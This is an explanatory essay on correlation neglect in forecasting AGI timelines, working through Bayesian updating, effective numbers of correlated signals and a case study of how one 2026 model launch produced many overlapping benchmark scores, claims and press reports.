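# Double counting correlated evidence from a single AI development

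## Evidence, likelihood ratios and independence

Double counting is the mistake of treating one piece of information as two. In forecasting, it usually happens when observations look separate but share an origin. The forecaster adjusts her estimate for each observation and moves it further than the information warrants. Economists call this correlation neglect.

It is easy to double count evidence when forecasting artificial intelligence. One advance (a single underlying development, such as a newly trained model or a new training method) can produce several benchmark records, a confident statement from a chief executive, a jump in revenue, a week of newspaper articles and revised predictions. Each of these is a signal, something a forecaster observes and might update on. How much she should update on them together depends on how they are related, and probability theory has exact terms for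 that relation.

The forecast here is a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the date when AGI arrives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, but most definitions describe a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. A full timeline spreads its probability over many years and leaves some for "never". The reasoning is easier to follow with only two hypotheses, that AGI arrives by the end of a stated year, such as 2035, or that it arrives later or never. A forecaster who puts 20% on the first hypothesis puts 80% on the second. This simplification has a drawback that appears only after several signals have come in.

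### Bayes' rule in odds form

A probability of 20% against 80% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes its simplest form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the signal, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. A ratio of 2 means the signal is twice as probable under the hypothesis as under the rival. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 shifts them toward the rival.

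In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of his textbook *Causality*, Judea Pearl gives the example of a householder woken at night by a burglar alarm. An attempted burglary sets off the alarm 95% of the time, and the alarm has a 1% chance of going off on a night without one, so the likelihood ratio is 95. But burglars target a given house on only one night in ten thousand, so the posterior odds of a burglary are about 0.0095. The alarm has raised the probability of a burglary almost a hundredfold, but that probability is still under 1%.

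Only the likelihood ratio enters the calculation, so a striking signal can provide little or no evidence. If a record score on some benchmark was almost certain this year whether AGI is near or far, the record has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. Henrion (1986), in *Should we Use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, describes the result as a kind of ledger in which the forecaster starts from the prior, adds the weight of each piece of supporting evidence and subtracts the weight of each piece against. With logarithms to base 2, odds of 0.25 become −2, and a signal with a likelihood ratio of 2 adds 1. A forecaster who double counts that signal adds the 1 twice.

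### What a second signal adds

Write H for the hypothesis and E1 and E2 for two signals. The chain rule of probability gives the chance of seeing both:

P(E1, E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1, H)

The vertical bar means "given". The same equation holds for the rival hypothesis, and dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of the pair:

ratio for both = [P(E1 | H) ÷ P(E1 | not H)] × [P(E2 | E1, H) ÷ P(E2 | E1, not H)]

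The first bracket is the ordinary likelihood ratio of E1. The second is the conditional likelihood ratio of E2, which is its ratio once the forecaster knows E1. This holds however the signals are related. Each further signal adds a ratio conditional on all the signals before it. The order of the signals doesn't affect the total, but it changes how much each one seems to contribute.

Two signals, E1 and E2, are conditionally independent if learning E1 makes no difference to the probability of E2 for someone who already knows which hypothesis is true. The conditional likelihood ratio of E2 then equals its ordinary likelihood ratio, so the ordinary ratios of the two signals can be multiplied. If E1 instead makes E2 certain whichever hypothesis is true, the conditional likelihood ratio of E2 is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and learning E2 after E1 should not change the forecast.

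Suppose the forecaster, who puts the probability of AGI arriving by 2035 at 20%, sees one signal with a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. If she then sees four exact copies of that signal, she should stay at 33%. If she treats all five as independent, she doubles her odds five times, from 0.25 to 8, and reaches a probability of 89%. Five independent signals of that strength would justify 89%, but she has only one.

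### Newspapers and broadcasts

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* contains the classic example of a copy that adds no evidence. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* paraphrases remark 265 as a case of someone buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. Wittgenstein was asking whether one memory can confirm another, and the example illustrates the principle that justification has to appeal to something independent. Anyone who has read the first copy already knows what the second will contain, whether or not the headline is true, so the second copy's likelihood ratio, conditional on the first, is exactly 1.

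Few real cases are so easy to spot. Henrion, writing shortly after the Chernobyl accident, used it as his example. A listener hears on the radio that the release of radioactive material may have killed several thousand people, and gives the report little credence. Other radio and television stations and then newspapers carry similar reports, and the listener comes to believe it. A couple of days later, it turns out that every report relied on the same wire-service story, which was based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow. The listener's belief should then fall a long way, but not below where it started, because one unconfirmed interview is still weak evidence and justifies a small update.

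Henrion was criticizing the software of his day, such as MYCIN, a 1970s expert system for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections. MYCIN attached a "certainty factor" to each rule and combined two supporting factors a and b as a + b − ab. Heckerman shows in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that this formula follows from Bayes' rule if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. In his translation, a certainty factor of 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2. Three news reports at 0.5 each combine to 0.875, which corresponds to a ratio of 8. The result is the same whether all three reporters went to Chernobyl or none did, because the program had no place to record where a report came from. Henrion thought that most people handle such cases well by intuition, but later experiments on correlation neglect cast doubt on this.

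Two newspapers' stories are only partly independent if they share a wire report but also include some reporting of their own. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) describes an experiment with this structure, in which computers play the role of the press. In one task, an agency estimates a quantity at 12. Three newspapers have their own estimates of 9, 10 and 0, all as reliable as the agency's, but each publishes the average of its own estimate and the agency's, so the published figures are 10.5, 11 and 6. A reader who averages the four published numbers, including the agency's, gets 9.88. One who works out the four original estimates and averages those gets 7.75. The first reader gives the agency's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of the quarter it should have.

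Ignoring the three newspapers would also be a mistake, since each contains an estimate that appears nowhere else. A partly dependent signal usually has a conditional likelihood ratio between 1 and its ordinary ratio, and finding the value requires knowing something about what the signals share.

Even a pure repetition can carry information if the person repeating the claim chooses whether to repeat it. Suppose an editor does no reporting but judges stories well, printing 90% of the true wire stories that reach her and 60% of the false ones. For a reader who has already seen the wire story, its appearance in her paper has a conditional likelihood ratio of 1.5. Alvin Goldman held that a novice weighing up disagreeing experts should give no extra weight to an opinion that wholly depends on another already counted. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in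 general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an assumption he is not entitled to make, though Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea. The chain rule accommodates both positions, because it weights a repetition by how much likelier it was if the claim is true than if it is false, given the evidence already counted. An automatic feed repeats true and false stories alike, so its ratio is 1, while a discerning editor's is higher, though usually much lower than a second investigation's would be.

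### Dependence given the hypothesis

Signals can be correlated without any double counting. Course slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, give a medical example. A lung tumour and an abnormal level of calcium in the blood tend to occur together because cancer causes both. But in the slides' simple model, among patients who have cancer, knowing whether a patient has a tumour doesn't help predict the calcium level. The two signs are correlated overall but independent given the disease, so a doctor may multiply their likelihood ratios. Any two good signs of the same disease will be correlated overall, because both are more common in patients who have it.

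Correlation between two signals leads to double counting if it remains once the hypothesis is fixed. Enke and Zimmermann likewise define correlation as conditional on the true state of the world. To test for it, a forecaster can suppose that AGI will arrive by 2035 and ask whether the first signal would still make her expect the second. She then asks the same question supposing that AGI will arrive later. If the answer is yes in either case, she cannot simply multiply the likelihood ratios.

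An example from Heckerman fails this test. Mr Holmes gets a telephone call from his neighbour Watson, a known practical joker, who says that Holmes's burglar alarm is sounding. Holmes then hears the same from the more reliable Mrs Gibbons. Even if Holmes knew for certain that a burglary had taken place, Watson's call would make him expect one from Mrs Gibbons, because both neighbours respond to a common cause, the alarm, rather than to the burglary itself.

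An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. It uses Pearl's numbers for the alarm and assumes that each neighbour, without consulting the others, telephones with probability 80% if the alarm sounds and 1% if it does not.

| Calls received | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability of burglary | Ratio if calls are treated as independent | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
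| 1 | 42 | 0.4% | 42 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 94 | 0.9% | about 1,800 | 15% |
| 3 | 95 | 0.9% | about 77,000 | 88% |

The second call adds some evidence because it makes a prank by the first caller much less plausible. Its likelihood ratio, given the first call, is about 2.2, compared with 42 for the first call. The third adds almost nothing. However many neighbours call, the combined likelihood ratio cannot exceed 95, the ratio for the alarm itself, because the calls can only show that the alarm went off.

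An AI advance can play the same role as the alarm. Reports of a new model may leave a forecaster certain that it exists and performs as its developer claims. How much the model should then shift her probability of AGI by 2035 depends on a separate likelihood ratio, which further reports cannot raise. This limit applies only to signals that bear on the hypothesis solely through the advance. If Mrs Gibbons had also seen a man climbing out of a window, her call would have given evidence of a burglary independent of the alarm.

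Earlier knowledge can also change what new evidence implies. Heckerman adds that Holmes's alarm is sensitive to earthquakes. If nobody has called to report the alarm, a radio bulletin about an earthquake doesn't change the probability of a burglary. After the calls, the same bulletin makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake could have set off the alarm. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, if a forecaster learns that a developer trained its model on a benchmark's test questions, a record score on that benchmark becomes weaker evidence of greater capability.

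A subtler dependence can arise when a forecaster uses only two hypotheses. Heckerman points out that clues to an aircraft's identity, such as its speed and the size of its fuselage, may be independent given each type of aircraft but dependent given "not this type", because that phrase covers many types. "Later than 2035" likewise covers many possible dates. Suppose a signal has probability 80% if AGI arrives by 2035, 60% if it arrives between 2036 and 2050, and 20% if it arrives after that or never. Suppose also that the forecaster thinks the last two cases are equally likely if AGI does not arrive by 2035. One such signal has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 40, or 2. Two signals that are independent given each period have a joint ratio of 3.2, not 4. Under the "later" hypothesis, the first signal makes 2036 to 2050 the more likely period, and the second signal is fairly likely in that period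 anyway, so its conditional likelihood ratio is only 1.6.

The remedy is to keep a separate probability for each period in which AGI might arrive. The forecaster multiplies each one by the probability of seeing the signal if AGI arrives in that period, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This removes the dependence that came from lumping the years together, but not the dependence between a copy and its original, which remains whatever year AGI arrives.

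## How one model launch becomes many signals

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a large language model. In the following weeks the launch led to benchmark records, an executive's statement that the AGI era had begun, a new top score on a composite index (one score computed from many benchmarks), heavy press coverage and at least one consultancy's announcement that AGI had arrived. All of these trace back to one trained model, but some added new information while others only repeated what people had read.

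### From the training run to the launch page

A developer's own staff are the first to see what a new model can do, because they test it during and after training. The public learns what the company chooses to publish. OpenAI began publishing about Astra's capabilities four weeks before the launch. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI cited internal tests from the previous few days and expert judgement, but gave no scores.

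Axios reported the news the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had told Axios first, so anyone who read both the post and the article had heard from only one source. On 18 August, OpenAI restated the finding in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) as one of its reasons for strengthening safeguards.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further and designated Astra as Critical, the first OpenAI model at that level, and this time it gave evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6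 Sol. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

So the designation contained new information, but anyone who had read the August post and already thought it likely learned less from it than the headline suggested. It also involved a judgement about where a threshold lies. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release because of the risk, which makes the claim harder to dismiss as a boast, although a warning about a product's power can also advertise it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the designation the same day, and OpenAI repeated both the designation and the 100% figure at the launch two days later. By then the cyber finding had reached the public at least six times.

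The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table of 40 rows in nine groups, from coding to long documents. The rows cover different skills, but every Astra score describes the same model. OpenAI tested its own models and listed each one's best score at any level of reasoning effort (a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering). Taking the best of several runs raises scores a little, and choosing which tests to list can raise them more. But OpenAI also included Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge on which Astra scored 57.2%, well behind the 65.0% of Claude Fable 5.1, from rival developer Anthropic.

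One of the rows gives Astra 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The same page rounds this to 98% in its opening paragraph. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to part of it, which could raise suspicions about the score. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI then had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the problems Epoch had held back. This is somewhat reassuring, but not conclusive, because both the problem set and the model have changed since. A high score was also no great surprise by September, since OpenAI's table gives Sol 83.0% and Fable 5.1 87.8% on the current version of Tier 4.

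### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

An outside evaluator can check the developer's honesty and competence, but it tests the same model, so its result isn't evidence of a second advance. It also makes its own choices about how to run the test. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two very different scores for Astra on launch day.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve all the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and sends back its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it decides to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's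 hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when the conversation gets long.

Both scores come from the same model playing the same games. A forecaster who treats them as two achievements, or as reports from two independent evaluators who agree, is double counting. Averaging the scores would also make little sense, because the Standard score allows a fair comparison between developers, while the Provider Adapter score describes what Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI built for it.

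Astra could work out nearly all the games, and the 37-point gap came mostly from the loss of its earlier reasoning on the Standard harness. The results at different effort settings fit this explanation. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning. On the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and it did worse at the "low" setting (17.5%) than at "none" (35.2%). So a benchmark score can depend heavily on the engineering around a model, which developers can improve without training a new model. How much this matters for a timeline depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

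Attentive readers knew about the effect before Astra came out. Sol had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations. Someone who had read that post and then learned of Astra's 62.7% would have expected a much higher score with the adapter. The 99.9% was still some evidence, since nobody could be sure that almost all the remaining failures would be eliminated, but its conditional likelihood ratio was much closer to 1 than its ordinary one.

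Many readers saw the scores in the opposite order. OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote on Astra's settings. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology site The Next Web, points out that these figures come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. The site admitted that its own launch coverage had used the mismatched pair, as had many other outlets. For readers of that coverage, the 62.7% was a reason to reverse part of an update they had already made, but the correct total update is the same in either order.

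ARC Prize's post also reports efficiency, which neither percentage measures. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed each level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. Someone who knew only the 99.9% score could not have been sure of the efficiency result, because a model could have solved every game by trying far more moves than a person would.

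### Indexes, headlines and forecasts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, ran Astra on its own set of benchmarks. Some of its results replicate OpenAI's. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and Artificial Analysis (2026) got 59% in one set-up and 56% in another. This close agreement makes it unlikely that OpenAI misreported the score, but the three figures are still one fact about Astra. Other results add new information. OpenAI's table puts Astra slightly ahead of Sol on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, by 74.1% to 72.7%, while Artificial Analysis got 68% for Astra and 72% for Sol. It also found that Astra did worse than Sol on a set of tasks from 44 occupations.

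Artificial Analysis' overall index shows how much noise the final calculation can add. On the version in OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2, about level with Sol and behind Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 53, level with Fable 5.1 and six points above Sol, on a version of the index that scored all three models lower. Artificial Analysis' undated page *GPT-6 Astra* lists 57. A forecaster who saw these scores without the index versions might think Astra had got worse and then partly recovered.

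On 16 September Epoch AI published Astra's value on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra came first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. The index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI takes some of those scores from developers' own reports. A forecaster may therefore already have counted some of the scores behind an ECI value. Epoch AI adds a method for weighing easy benchmarks against hard ones. It also fits the index to all models at once, so Astra's value could move to 165 or 167 without anyone testing Astra again.

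Executives' claims are further from the measurements. OpenAI's launch page announces that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which only restates the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI welcomed his listeners at the press briefing to the AGI era. ARC Prize wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. It would almost certainly have written this whatever Astra's score, because it had made clear at the benchmark's launch, months earlier, that saturating it would not prove AGI. Brockman and ARC Prize disagree about how to interpret the result, and it would be a mistake to count the disclaimer as a signal against AGI that cancels Brockman's signal for it.

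Sales reflect what customers will pay for, which no benchmark measures. But OpenAI charges developers two and a half times as much for Astra as it charged for Sol, so revenue could rise without any growth in use. September's revenue reports also include income from older products.

Press reports mostly repeat evidence from other sources. They can add original reporting, as The Next Web did when it checked the harnesses, or a different emphasis. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, led with the lower score on launch day, when others led with the higher one. The two kinds of article reflect different editorial judgements about the same test. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* is closer to Wittgenstein's second copy of the newspaper, since it largely repeats Artificial Analysis's text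 from the launch.

Forecasters come last and can draw on everything before them. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, relies on the ARC-AGI-3 result to argue that the first of its four stages of AGI has begun. A forecaster can add a comparison with what she expected. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) is an example from an earlier launch. Its author had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025. GPT-5 was an improvement, but not on that scale, and he concluded that AGI before 2029 had become substantially less likely. A reader who already knows GPT-5's scores can learn from his reasoning, but should not count the scores again just because they changed his forecast.

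The table lists the main signals in order of date.

| Date (2026) | Signal | Publisher | Immediate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical cyber capability "cannot" be ruled out | OpenAI, Axios | OpenAI's internal tests and expert assessments |
| 1 September | Critical cyber designation | OpenAI, Axios | Further tests and expert assessments by OpenAI |
| 3 September | ARC-AGI-3: 62.7% | ARC Prize | ARC Prize's run, Standard harness, maximum effort |
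| 3 September | ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% | ARC Prize | ARC Prize's run, Provider Adapter harness, high effort |
| 3 September | Claim that Astra saturates ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI | The 99.9% score |
| 3 September | Statement that ARC Prize does not claim Astra is AGI | ARC Prize | Its reading of both scores, in line with its earlier policy |
| 3 September | FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6% | OpenAI | OpenAI's launch table, using Epoch AI's problems |
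| 9 September | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: 53 | Artificial Analysis | The company's own test runs |
| 16 September | ECI: 166 | Epoch AI | Benchmark scores from several sources |

### Tests for a shared cause

A forecaster can usually find out whether two signals share a cause by asking where they came from. The quickest check is whether they concern the same model, dataset or informant. Names can be misleading, however. According to a footnote to OpenAI's launch table, the scores listed under Claude Fable on two of the tests come from Claude Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. Someone who reads of one record by Mythos and another by Fable may think two models have advanced. Datasets can also overlap unnoticed. Terminal-Bench has its own row in OpenAI's table, and it is also one of the tests in Artificial Analysis's index, which has another row.

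She can also check whether one signal cites the other. Forrester's announcement and OpenAI's saturation claim both trace back to ARC Prize's test. But signals that don't cite each other may still share a source. The Axios article and the OpenAI post of 7 August would have shared an informant even if neither had mentioned the other.

These checks can show that two signals are connected, but not how much evidence the second adds. To judge that, it helps to ask whether someone who knew the first signal would have expected the second under each hypothesis. Astra's 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, is unsurprising under either hypothesis because Sol already had 94.6% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 95.3%.

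The last question is whether one signal could have come out differently while the other stayed the same. One way to check is to imagine a retraction. If ARC Prize withdrew the 99.9% figure, OpenAI's claim of saturation would lose its basis, but the FrontierMath score would not change.

A signal can do well on this test even if it comes from the same model as another. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A forecaster who knew only that Astra had almost completed FrontierMath Tier 4 could not have deduced this, and might have guessed zero problems or ten. The result deserves its own update, even though it comes from the same model and one of the authors works at Epoch AI, which also produced Tier 4.

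### Where one advance ends

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra. Different teams trained the two models, neither is a copy of the other, and either training run could have failed while the other succeeded. They count as two advances under the checks on models and citations.

But their makers share methods, hardware and published research, so an advance in any of these can improve both models at once. The models' scores are close, with a tie on Artificial Analysis's index and a two-point gap on ECI. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI had also set the same price as Anthropic. Both companies' models have contributed to new results in mathematics as well. OpenAI announced at Astra's launch that the model had helped show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous record of 240. Five days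 later, Axios reported in *AI is changing math* (2026) that Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis after about 60 subagents worked for a day and a half.

Similarities in how the models work may also point to a shared cause. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the ARC-AGI-3 record from Sol earlier in the summer with 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Opus 5 translated the puzzles into algebraic notation, which researchers had not seen a model do before. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, and ARC Prize remarked that it had seen similar behaviour in other models. Perhaps both companies trained their models in a similar way, or perhaps algebra is a good way to describe these puzzles and two quite different training methods led to it. The developers do not publish enough about their training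 to settle this.

A forecaster can ask how probable the second launch's results were, given the first launch, both if AGI is near and if it is far. She can do this without deciding whether there was one advance or two. To the extent that a shared improvement explains both launches, the second was predictable and adds little evidence. The new evidence comes from results the second developer might have failed to achieve. Epoch AI's indexes for separate subjects suggest where those results are. Astra has a record 170 on the mathematics index, which Fable 5.1 does not match, but Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. A forecaster who expects AGI to come through automated programming therefore learns something from Fable 5.1 that she would not have learned from Astra's scores.

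Two rivals nearly caught up with Astra within ten weeks of its launch. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3 on 13 October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on 9 November. Both scores probably relied on the provider's own memory features, as Astra's 99.9% did. These results should not be counted as two more breakthroughs of Astra's size, since Astra had already shown that the games were within reach and that keeping a model's reasoning helps greatly. But catching up was not automatic. In the same period, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, and Anthropic's own smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 2.82%.

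Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster gives a rival a 70% chance of matching Astra within ten weeks if AGI arrives by 2035, and a 50% chance if it arrives later. If the rival succeeds, the conditional likelihood ratio is 1.4. If a second rival then succeeds, the ratio is lower still, because the first success has made it more likely that the necessary methods are widely known.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's next model. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The newsletter thezvi reported that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. The adapter score was only 0.1 points above a two-month-old result. The Standard score rose by 7.6 points and could have risen much further or not at all, so it better indicates what had changed.

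## How much several correlated signals are worth

Five signals from one AI advance usually carry more information than one independent signal but less than five independent ones. A forecaster who knows how strongly the signals' errors are correlated can calculate the effective number of signals, which is the number of independent signals that would carry as much information as the correlated ones.

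### Measurements with correlated errors

Suppose k tests all measure the same quantity, such as the general capability of a new model. Each result equals the true value plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance v. Any two errors have correlation ρ, so they are independent if ρ is 0 and identical if ρ is 1.

Because the tests are equally reliable and equally correlated, their plain average contains everything they reveal about the true value. The variance of the sum of the errors is the k separate variances plus a term for each pair:

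variance of the sum = kv + k(k − 1)ρv

Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = v[1 + (k − 1)ρ] ÷ k

The average of n independent tests would have variance v ÷ n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number:

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the effective number is k, and if ρ is 1, the effective number is 1. For any value of ρ in between, it rises with k but stays below 1 ÷ ρ.

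| Number of signals | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 4.17 | 1.90 | 1.23 |
| Ceiling | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second signal adds a third of an independent signal and the tenth adds less than a fiftieth. The result comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which studies how much a decision maker gains by consulting more experts. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) calls the answer surprising and says that one more correlated expert adds "usually very little". Survey statisticians use the same correction for correlation, called the design effect, when they interview several people from one household or village.

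The effective number also gives the size of the update in a simple case. If each hypothesis predicts a single value for the quantity and all the tests give the same result, the joint likelihood ratio is one signal's ratio raised to the power of the effective number. In the earlier example of five signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the forecaster should move from 20% to 33% if the signals are exact copies and to 89% if they are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, the five are worth 1.67 signals, so their joint ratio is 2 to the power of 1.67, or about 3.2, and she should move to 44%.

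### Why more reports stop helping

The ceiling is easiest to understand when the signals all come from one imperfect source. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, works through this case. The source equals the truth plus an error with variance σ². Each of m reports equals the source plus an error of its own, with variance ν². The variance of the reports' average is then

σ² + ν² ÷ m

Adding reports shrinks the second term but not the first. If ten analysts read the same evaluator's results, averaging their conclusions removes most of their individual misreadings, but any mistake the evaluator made remains. The correlation ρ equals σ² ÷ (σ² + ν²), which is the share of each report's error variance that comes from the source. If that share is three quarters, no number of reports can be worth more than 1.33 independent ones.

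The limit is even lower if the reports also share mistakes in reading the source. Bara is concerned with teams of AI agents built on one model, which may all misread a document in the same way. Journalists who rely on the same misleading chart would have the same problem.

Bara simulated an analyst who treated correlated reports from one source as independent. The source and the individual reports contributed equal error variance, so ρ was 0.5. The analyst's intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but they did so 92% of the time with two reports, 69% with eight, and only 38% with 32, which together were worth 1.94 independent reports.

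A report from a new source helps much more than another report from an old one. If the sources are independent of each other, the forecaster can calculate the effective number of reports from each source and add these numbers up. At the same correlation of 0.5, sixteen reports from one source are worth 1.9 independent reports. Sixteen reports spread evenly over four sources are worth 6.4, and sixteen reports from sixteen different sources are worth the full 16.

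### Yes-or-no reports

Many signals are closer to a yes or a no than to a measurement, such as an expert's judgment of whether a threshold has been crossed. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact weights for such signals in an artificial world they built to test language models.

A hidden state is either yes or no. Two sources observe it, and each is right with probability a. Each source then issues three reports. Each report independently flips the source's answer with probability e and otherwise repeats it.

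A single report is right if the source was right and the report didn't flip, or if the source was wrong and the report did. Its reliability is therefore a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Shao and colleagues held this reliability at 65% and varied only the dependence, which they define as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At a dependence of 0, the source is always right and each report has an independent 35% chance of error. At a dependence of 1, the reports are perfect copies of a source that is right 65% of the time.

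The table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The last column gives the result of the formula for normally distributed errors at the same correlation.

| Dependence | Source is right | Report flips | Added by second report | Added by third report | Weight of all three | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
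| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 1.875 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 1.364 |
| 1 | 65.0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The row for 0.3 shows how the weights are calculated. If the true state is yes, three yes reports occur when the source is right and no report flips, or when the source is wrong and all three flip. The total probability is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³, or about 0.387. If the true state is no, the same reasoning gives about 0.135. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 2.87, while a single report has a ratio of 65 ÷ 35, or 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power 1.702 is 2.87, the three reports are worth 1.702 independent ones. The normal formula gives slightly too much weight because yes-or-no reports behave differently from bell-curve errors.

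The common advice to count each source once is exactly right only for pure copies. When three reports agree, following this advice discards about 40% of their evidence at a dependence of 0.3 and about a fifth at 0.6.

Two yes reports and one no report from the same source are together worth exactly one yes report at any dependence below 1, because a yes and a no cancel out.

This affects how a forecaster should count each source once. The forecaster could keep the earliest report and ignore the rest, or take the majority view among the source's reports and give it the weight of one report. Shao and colleagues compared both methods with the exact answer and with treating every report as independent. The next table converts their results into the typical error in the final probability, in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error).

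| Rule | Dependence 0 | Dependence 0.3 | Dependence 0.6 | Dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all reports as independent | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Keep each source's earliest report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Take each source's majority view | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Keeping only the earliest report is worse than naive double counting when the dependence is 0.3 or less. The majority rule is better than double counting when the dependence is 0.3 or more, and it is never worse than keeping the earliest report. Overcorrecting for dependence can therefore do as much harm as double counting. These figures are for two sources with three reports each and would differ for other arrangements.

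### How quickly a strong conclusion weakens

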